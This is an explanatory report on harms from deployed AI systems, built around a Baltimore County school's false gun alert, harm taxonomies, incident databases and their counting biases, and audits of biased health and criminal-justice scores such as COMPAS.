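# Harms of deployed AI systems to individuals and groups

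## What counts as harm from a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation uses on real people and decisions. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to look for fraud, and police forces to search for suspects. People also confide in chatbots. When the output is wrong, or when people act on it badly, someone may lose a job, a treatment, a benefit or their liberty. Harm in this sense falls on identifiable people or social groups. It differs from the catastrophes that some researchers expect from more powerful future systems, and from economic changes that appear only in national statistics.

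Researchers and regulators use several overlapping sets of terms to describe harm from deployed AI systems. A false alarm at a school near Baltimore is a useful test case for these terms because investigators have reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software that scans camera footage for firearms at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, aged 16. About twenty minutes later, police officers drove up to Allen as he waited outside the school with friends after football practice. They pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, Allen told The Baltimore Banner. They found the empty Doritos bag that he had put in his pocket earlier.

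The software comes from Omnilert, a Virginia security company. Omnilert is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The school district, which has connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras, is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The *users* are the people who handle the output, here Omnilert's monitoring staff, the district's safety officials and the school's principal. Allen was an *affected person* because the system's use had consequences for him, although he didn't use it himself and had no say in how it was set up.

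According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who receives alerts for information only, reported it to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, the officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23.

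Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can make it easy to miss the text message announcing a cancellation. On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They allege that officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. No court has yet tested that account.

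### Harm, risk, incident and hazard

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), a common starting point in philosophy, defines harm as a setback to a person's interests. Bodies that collect reports of AI failures need a definition that is easier to apply. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published the most widely used set of terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The terms are based on a comparison of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

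Harm from a deployed AI system can be actual or potential. *Risk* concerns potential harm and combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, including a near miss.

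By these terms, the Kenwood event was a hazard at 7:06, when the alert had been cancelled and nobody was hurt. It had become an incident by the time officers had handcuffed Allen. Spokespeople for Omnilert and the district said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended. Even if they are right, the event remains an incident, because the OECD definition includes direct and indirect harm from the use of a system as well as from its malfunction.

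The number of hazards that preceded this incident is harder to establish. The students claim that more than 99 per cent of the alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general's figures are narrower. Omnilert's monitoring operation filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so an alert without a police call is not always an error. But every false alert that reached school staff could have ended as this one did, because the same people received the alerts by the same route.

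The OECD also has a category of *serious* incident, for deaths, serious harm to health and serious violations of rights, and lets each jurisdiction set the threshold for "serious". Incidents that meet the European Union's legal definition of serious must be reported, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition leaves out many harms an ordinary reader would call serious.

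### Five kinds of harm

Officials can use the OECD's list to decide whether to record an event, but it is less useful to engineers who want to know what to look for. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) presents a taxonomy written for those engineers. A sociotechnical harm is one that arises from a model together with the people, institutions and rules around it.

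The team, most of them at Google, searched a large index of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm" and found 85 articles. They found 125 more items by following citations and searching the output of particular organisations. They discarded 38 that were off the subject or unavailable in full, leaving 172. Two researchers independently recorded every description of harm in these texts, adding a new code for each new kind. The team then grouped the codes, usually keeping the term cited most in the literature, and repeated the grouping three times. Finally, they walked engineers, product managers, ethicists and social scientists through the draft and revised its wording, producing a final list of five categories.

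| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from marginalised groups, in areas such as work, housing or health care | A system that matches candidates to employers ranks men's résumés above other people's |
| Quality-of-service | A system fails more often for some groups than for others | Speech recognition makes about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
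| Representational | A system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Interpersonal | A system's features damage relations between people, or a person's privacy, autonomy or well-being | Advertising software keeps showing maternity clothes to a woman who has miscarried |
| Social system | Damage builds up in institutions, culture, politics or the environment | Bots make it look as if a large public shares one opinion |

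Shelby and colleagues found strong consensus in the literature on what allocative, quality-of-service and representational harm mean, but they assembled the interpersonal and social-system categories themselves from more scattered descriptions. Those two categories cover very different harms, from identity theft to water contamination. The review covers what computing researchers had written, mostly in English and from a Western standpoint, and leaves out the work of community campaigners. It catalogues recognised harms, and the team warn that a fixed list can discourage people from imagining others. The categories also overlap. For example, if speech recognition fails for a job applicant in a recorded video interview, a quality-of-service harm becomes an allocative one.

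### Where harm arises

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three layers at which an evaluator can look for harm. The *capability* layer covers the system by itself, including its components and the outputs it produces under test. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes, including whether they understand and trust its output. The *systemic* layer covers the system's effect on the institutions, economy and natural environment around it. For example, if a chatbot produces a false medical claim, a tester can find the claim at the capability layer. Whether a patient believes it and skips a treatment can be seen at the human interaction layer, and whether a health service has more emergency admissions as a result can be seen only at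 the systemic layer.

The framework was designed for systems that generate text and images, but its layers also fit a weapons detector fairly well. At the capability layer, the software mistook a hand and a reflective bag for a firearm, with a stated probability of 90 per cent if the students' complaint is accurate. At the interaction layer, an Omnilert reviewer looked at the image and wrongly passed it on as a gun, and the principal overlooked the cancellation. The remaining failures lay in the arrangements between the school and the police. Fifteen people received the alert, an administrator could send an already cancelled warning to a police officer, and that officer's call reached the precinct as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

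Charles County, another Maryland district, installed the same product in the same year but sends its alerts only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Stoddard also said the district had had no false positives, meaning no alerts about people who had no weapon. He was describing his own programme, and he seems to use the term loosely, since he also described alerts about students with toy guns. Still, his account makes it plausible that the same software can be much less dangerous in a different organisation.

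### Who was hurt, and what was lost

The people hurt at Kenwood were Allen and, according to the complaint, three friends who were standing near him. They lost their dignity and, for some minutes, their liberty. According to his grandfather, Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where police apprehended him. The harm was not allocative, because nobody lost a job, a benefit or a school place. In the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, distress and loss of dignity are interpersonal harms, while unreasonable searches and wrongful arrests are social-system harms because they damage the legal system. The second classification is awkward because a wrongful search happens to a particular person, even though it may well also weaken public trust in the police. An assessor who reads "social system" as "diffuse" could overlook the person who was searched or arrested.

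Whether the case also involved harm to a group is in dispute, and the phrase has two meanings. A group can be harmed because its members individually experience more errors than other people do. Each of these harms is to a person, and the group pattern is a difference in rates. A group can also be harmed *as* a group when a system demeans or erases it, even if no individual loses anything. Shelby and colleagues cite an image search for "thug" that showed mostly Black men, and quote a participant in one study who said that it "damages all the Black community".

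All four students are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software singled out students of colour. The inspector general concluded that it "did not show any bias", reasoning that it detects objects and takes no account of race or gender. That reasoning does not establish the conclusion, because software can ignore race as an input and still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it is less accurate for dark skin in poor light. Testing for bias would require comparing false alert rates across groups, since one false alarm cannot show whether the software is biased. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, separately questioned whether the principal would have contacted the police over white students. That question concerns the interaction layer, so no finding about the software can resolve it.

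### Whether fear is enough

If the officers had driven past and Allen had learned the next day that a camera had misidentified him as a gunman, he might still have been frightened. Would that count as harm?

Fear could count as harm under the OECD's definitions, because Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under harm to health. Shelby and colleagues likewise list distress and loss of dignity as harms. The argument for counting fear is that it changes how people live. Even in his first interview, when he said he was still comfortable at school, Allen said he would now stay indoors after practice.

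The opposing view has a long history in law. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), New York's highest court refused damages to a woman who had miscarried after horses almost ran her down. The horses had not touched her, and the judges thought people could too easily feign injuries caused by fright alone. The same court dropped the rule in 1961, but the worry behind it remains. Fear varies from person to person and is hard for others to verify, and if every uneasy feeling about AI counted as harm, almost every deployment would be an incident. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a companion article to the definitions, concedes that psychological harms may be less tangible and harder to quantify than financial loss.

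Psychological harm can be hard to prove, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence, such as treatment or a lasting change in behaviour, but the difficulty is a poor reason to deny that the harm exists. Distress caused by something a system did to a person is an effect of that event and can be investigated. Anxiety about what a system might do in the future is a response to a hazard, and counting it as an incident would blur the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards.

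### Worse off than what?

Saying that someone is worse off implies a comparison, either with how they were before or with how they would have been otherwise. In the second comparison, which philosophers call the counterfactual account, the alternative is that the system was not used, or that the deployer did something else it realistically could have done.

The before-and-after test and the counterfactual test give the same answer for Allen, but they differ over refusals. A loan applicant whom a scoring system wrongly turns down has exactly as much money as the day before, so the applicant is not harmed under the before-and-after test. That test would also exclude most other allocative harm. Under the counterfactual test, the applicant is harmed if a sound procedure would have approved the loan.

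A safeguard can fail to prevent harm without adding to it. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the attack has sued Omnilert, alleging that its gun detector was running and missed the handgun. The victims were worse off than before the shooting, but whether the gun detector made them worse off depends on what the school would have had in its place. If it would have had nothing, the same shooting would probably have happened, and the system did not add to the harm. If the school went without guards or metal detectors because it relied on the system, the system may have added to the harm. The lawsuit also claims that Omnilert did not adequately disclose the product's limits, which matters because a buyer who knew them might have chosen other protection.

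The counterfactual test is the more useful of the two for deployed systems, but it has a known defect. If two lenders use the same faulty score, each can say that the other would have refused the applicant anyway, so under the test neither lender counts as having caused harm. The test also leaves room to choose a comparison that makes the system look better. Where software replaces an official's judgement, for example, the result depends heavily on how often that official was wrong. Benefits to other people do not cancel a loss. A Baltimore County councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped to prevent bad outcomes. Those cases are relevant to whether the district should keep the system, but not to whether it harmed Allen.

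The choice of alternative also affects what a deployer would need to change. The software looks like the source of Allen's ordeal if the alternative is a school with no detector. If the alternative is the same detector under Charles County's rules, the alert would have ended in the security office at 7:06, so the fault lies in who received it.

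## How common are these harms, and how good are the records?

The alert at Kenwood High School is unusually well documented because Taki Allen spoke to reporters and an inspector general investigated. Few people harmed by AI systems get that much attention, and nobody keeps a complete count of them. The closest substitutes are public collections of cases, which volunteers, editors and software compile mostly from news reports. These collections are good evidence that a kind of harm happens, but not of how often it does.

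### Three collections of cases

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's accident records, hoping that developers would learn from one another's failures. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through a web form. Human editors accept it if it plausibly alleges that an AI system played a part in a harm or near harm. All reports about one event share an incident number, and on 6 December 2026 the highest number on the front page was 1880, a close estimate of the total number of incidents.

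By spring 2026, just 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, while some run keyword searches.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on public submissions and human editors. Its scope is wider: it includes controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms that some people would not call AI. It held hundreds of cases in 2025. Human annotators label the cases by type of harm, which is one reason Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) chose it to rank harms by severity in *AI Harmonics*.

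The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is largely automatic. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else. When its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,100 five weeks earlier.

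### Why the totals differ tenfold

Part of the gap between the OECD's total and the AI Incident Database's comes from what each counts. In spring 2026, 5,312 of the OECD monitor's 14,530 entries were hazards, not incidents. The software applies the hazard label loosely, including to stories that aren't near misses in any ordinary sense. The hazards dated 10 November 2026 include a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

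Duplicates inflate the OECD's total further. The software groups articles within a moving window of four days, so a follow-up story a week later can appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

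The contents of the smaller collection depend on what a handful of people have had time to look for, so it is not necessarily the more accurate one. Its editor, Atherton (2026), describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how it gained 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026. Reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press, and at least 15 of the new entries concern that small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of where harm is frequent.

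The same batch includes an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Because editors keep adding old cases, the totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions. A graph of incidents per year therefore partly reflects how much work editors have done.

### Who comes to harm in the recorded cases

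In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) grouped all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025 by who was harmed. They developed the groups as they read the cases, and two of the researchers labelled the incidents and checked each other's work.

Members of the public were harmed in 39 per cent of incidents, users of the system in 35 per cent and vulnerable people in 34 per cent. "The public" means people going about ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street, visiting a hospital or applying for a government service, and also includes victims of scams. "Vulnerable" means people harmed because of a protected characteristic, such as poverty or old age.

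The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one incident can involve several groups, and one person can belong to more than one. A school pupil, for instance, counts as vulnerable because they are a child and as a member of the public because school is compulsory. Allen would probably count as both under these definitions.

The 39 per cent figure for harm to the public does not necessarily apply to all harm from AI, because journalists favour surprising and controversial events, almost all the reports are in English, and a few prolific contributors shape the collection. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and they suspect that the number reflects the interests of a small team of editors. Still, a safety check limited to a system's users would miss a large part of the harm already on record.

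### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined all three collections in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* to study harm to people under 18. After removing duplicates, they had 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The results therefore depend heavily on the OECD's automated search of the news.

For each incident the team chose one main failure, the one most directly behind the reported harm.

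| Main failure | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Unsuitable settings, broken rules, designs that invite too much trust, weak oversight | 779 (59%) |
| Misuse | Malicious, undisclosed or unintended uses | 297 (22%) |
| Technical failure | Unreliable or invented output, poor data | 196 (15%) |
| Privacy | Leaks and mishandling of children's data | 59 (4%) |

In a typical deployment failure, Snap added a chatbot in 2023 to an app with many teenage users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In a typical misuse, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes.

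The labels require judgement. On a random sample of 150 incidents, the team measured how far two coders agreed before discussing their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers conventionally require more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The coders had particular trouble telling unsuitable settings from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use. Confusing either pair doesn't change the main totals, because each pair falls within a single row of the table.

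The limit of one main failure per incident is a more serious weakness. The team use the Kenwood alert as a worked example and code it as a technical failure, although they also write that its severity came from the school's procedures. They list the lack of any human confirmation before armed police responded as a contributing cause, but district officials had checked the alert and cancelled it, and the police came anyway. If coders can misclassify such a well-documented case, they have probably misclassified others that rest on a single short article. The gap is large enough to make it plausible that deployment failures outnumber technical ones, but the exact split deserves little weight.

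### Complaints on Reddit

Many people who have a bad experience with AI would never think of contacting a journalist. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google, searched Reddit for such experiences. They chose the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest share of posts about harm from AI and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A Google language model, following instructions the team had refined on hand-labelled examples, identified about 575,000 posts about harm. It summarised each one, extracted short descriptions of the problem, merged similar descriptions and arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing taxonomy.

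To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Precision, the share of accepted posts that were about harm from AI, was 0.70. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about harm from AI.

The model's recall, the share of genuine posts it caught, was 0.97 in the sample, but this overstates its recall across the whole collection. In the sample, one of the 50 posts it rejected was genuine. The model rejected up to 5.1 million posts in total, and if one in 50 of those was genuine, it missed about 100,000. Recall would then be nearer 0.8, though this is a rough guess because it is based on a single miss.

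Many of the remaining posts do not describe what the OECD would call an incident. The most common label, on 45 per cent of posts, is user frustration, which includes subscription problems and minor annoyances. The team also included posts that express dread about AI in general. It deliberately picked the forums where posts about harm from AI were most frequent, so the share it found, 575,000 of 5.7 million posts or about one in ten, does not apply to Reddit as a whole.

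The study is more useful for finding kinds of harm than for counting them. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy that experts compiled from the research literature. Theirs fully covered 13 of the 24 and partly covered eight. They had no match for three abstract topics, including the centralisation of power and the welfare of AI systems. In the other direction, Reddit users described several problems that the MIT taxonomy lacks:

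- pay algorithms that gig workers find unpredictable and unfair
- companies using customers' data to train models without real consent
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI tools too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

About 8,500 posts concern this kind of grief. Their number peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The team could see each peak within days, whereas experts may take months or years to revise a taxonomy. A filter that is wrong three times in ten can still help uncover a neglected problem, as long as someone then reads the posts.

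Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised communities are likely to be under-represented. More than 70 per cent of the posts describe harm to the person writing, so the method is also likely to miss people who do not know that an AI system harmed them, such as someone refused a loan because of a score they never saw.

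### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports about a harm is the product of how much people use the systems concerned, how often a use leads to harm, and what share of that harm people report. More reports may mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. For example, the OECD's chart shows that coverage of incidents and hazards has grown but has fallen as a share of all news about AI.

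Suppose a database holds 120 reports of one harm and 60 of another. If 10 per cent of cases of the first harm are reported, there are 1,200 cases. If only 2 per cent of cases of the second are reported, there are 3,000, so the harm with half as many reports is two and a half times as common. Accounting for how much the AI systems involved are used could change the comparison again.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
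|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 60 |
| Share of cases reported | 10% | 2% |
| Actual cases | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Uses of the system | 1 million | 100 million |
| Cases per million uses | 1,200 | 30 |

Harm B affects more people, but a single use of the system behind harm A is 40 times as likely to cause harm. A health service planning support for victims needs the number of cases, while a person deciding whether to use a system needs the number per use. A database supplies only the number of cases (the top row).

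In the AI Incident Database, entries about chatbots responding badly to American users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used surveys, web traffic and company figures to estimate the total number of conversations in which these users sought such support. By their estimate, the total grew from about 4 million to 12 million, while conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, much less than the sixfold rise in database entries, and their share of all such conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

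These estimates are uncertain because they apply OpenAI's data about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and because a bad response does not necessarily injure anyone. The team calculated only a 59 per cent probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell. But the exercise shows how misleading a raw count can be.

### Harms that go unrecorded

A case must pass six stages to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm, realise that an AI system was involved and make a record that survives. Somebody must then report it, the report must reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases reaching each stage passed it, fewer than two in 100 would enter the database.

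Some harms are much more likely to become known than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can spread online within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to investigate, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

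Of the 148 AI Incident Database entries that Atherton grouped by theme, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and only five concern jobs, pricing and profiling. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify a larger sample of the same database's reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the tracker's totals for June 2026: of 1,498 incidents, 567 involved malicious actors, 243 involved discrimination and toxic content, and 24 involved socioeconomic and environmental harm. People usually find out that a scammer has taken their money, but rejected job applicants seldom learn that software ranked them low. The small numbers for allocative harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, are therefore weak evidence that these harms are rare.

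Slow and private harms are also less likely to be reported. In the study of children, sexualised depiction was the main harm to the child in 316 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against ranking the two by these counts, because a fake nude image circulating in a school is a distinct event that reporters can describe, while dependence on an app builds up over months at home.

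More effort can lower the language barrier, as the Kosovo search showed. The OECD monitor's entries for 10 November 2026 include cases from Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria and South Korea. But the monitor still covers only events that news outlets chose to report.

### What other evidence can add

Audits study a system directly instead of relying on complaints. An auditor who can examine all of a system's decisions can compare results between groups, including people who never knew that software had assessed them. For example, an individual patient could hardly have noticed that a sepsis-prediction algorithm made significantly more errors in hospitals than its developer had advertised. However, audits require access, and each covers one system over a limited period.

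Surveys reach people who would never complain in public, and because the number of people asked is known, they can estimate how common a harm is. They suit harms that victims can recognise, such as fake sexual images, which Mengesha and colleagues consider common enough to measure across a whole population. They work badly when AI systems score people without their knowledge, because those people cannot report it. Surveys can also measure how often people use AI. One from October 2025 found that 35 per cent of American adults under 50 turned to AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

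Court cases can bring out internal documents and sworn testimony, which are often the best evidence of what went wrong in a particular incident. But lawsuits come late, and only people with the means to sue can bring them. A complaint is one side's account until a court has tested it, and a settlement may leave the central facts unresolved.

Only companies have detailed data on how many people use their systems and for what. Those data could be used to turn many counts of harm into rates, but companies mostly choose what to release. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. As of May 2026, Google had released no such figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, so an estimate for the whole market has to assume that Gemini's users resemble ChatGPT's.

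## What goes wrong when a score decides who gets care, credit, housing or bail?

A score is a number that a model calculates for each person from past records. Hospitals, insurers, landlords, lenders and courts rank people by their scores, or treat people above and below a cutoff differently. The unfair refusals that result are called allocative harms. Few people learn that a score led to their refusal, so most of what researchers know about these cases comes from audits and lawsuits.

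### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are scarce, so they buy software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product. The audit drew on data that outsiders rarely get: the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015, the data behind those scores, and the same patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results.

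The problem began with the choice of what to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but no database has a column for need, so the developer used the next year's health care spending. Spending seemed a reasonable substitute because sick people generally cost more and insurers record every bill. It was a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of what its users care about. The model predicted spending well. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same.

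Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because people who have trouble reaching a doctor have smaller medical bills. Smaller bills led to lower scores, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score. At the cutoff for automatic referral to the programme, the top 3 per cent of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. This disparity arose even though the developer had left race out of the model's inputs.

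To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that this raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the calculation uses each patient's actual illnesses, which a hospital can't fully know in advance. In a more realistic exercise, the team trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the patients in the top 3 per cent when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

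A count of diagnoses is also only a proxy for illness, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But this would tend to understate illness among Black patients, and the team found the same pattern in laboratory results and blood pressure readings, so the finding is about as solid as an audit of one hospital can be.

The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. That figure was calculated from stored records, so it does not measure how many more patients later got a nurse. New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product, to stop using it unless the company could show that it did not discriminate.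 In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

### The COMPAS dispute

Choosing a better target for a score to predict would not settle every argument about fairness. In 2016 two organisations examined the same criminal justice score and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was biased, though both had calculated their figures correctly.

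COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw its scores when deciding whom to release before trial. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged as likely to reoffend.

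| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the score flagged | 72% | 52% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the score flagged | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica emphasised the last row, which shows that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as dangerous. Northpointe responded with the row above it, arguing that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups because about six in ten flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend.

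### Why a score cannot equalise everything

Both sides could be right because the two kinds of equality conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that several common criteria of fairness cannot all hold when one group reoffends more often than another. The proof needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people who will reoffend.
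- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of future reoffenders whom the score flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* will reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN* × TPR of them. Those correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

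FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are equal, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and TPR is 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
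| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

People in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, although the score catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. The same arithmetic applies to fraud flags and face matching.

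In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova wrote that this effect explained the gaps ProPublica had found. The formula allows a rough check. If white defendants in Broward County had reoffended at the Black defendants' rate of 51 per cent, with PPV and TPR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38 per cent instead of 23. The difference in base rates thus accounts for most of the gap. Much of the rest reflects the higher TPR for Black defendants, which a single cutoff tends to produce when one group's scores are generally higher.

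The result rules out a score with equal PPV, TPR and FPR for groups with different base rates, unless the score makes no false accusations or catches nobody. A court can still equalise two of the three. For example, it could cut group A's false positive rate to 20 per cent and keep PPV at 0.6, but it would then catch only 30 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 70. A more accurate score would also narrow the gap in false positive rates shown in the table, without closing it. With a PPV of 0.8, the rates would be 17.5 and 7.5 per cent.

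The formula also takes the base rates as given, and no algebra can show whether they were measured correctly. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new charges, which are a proxy for crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate is too high, and some of the flags counted as correct reflect policing.

Finally, the harm depends on what follows a flag. Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when people with high scores receive stricter penalties. A false positive does little harm if the flag only triggers a text message about the court date, but if it leads to jail, someone who would have stayed out of trouble may lose a job or a home. When a flag can lead to jail, Northpointe's defence is incomplete, because it covers only the people the score flagged and so doesn't show what share of harmless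 people were flagged.

### Length of stay as a limit on care

UnitedHealth, which owns the firm behind the biased health score, is also the defendant in a prominent lawsuit over algorithmic denial of care. Its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the American public insurance for people over 65, cover *post-acute care*, such as nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth runs a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

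Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death, according to Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that medical records show the fractures, that Lokken's side appealed and that the plan did not cover his later care. It denies the lawsuit's central claim, that software made the decision.

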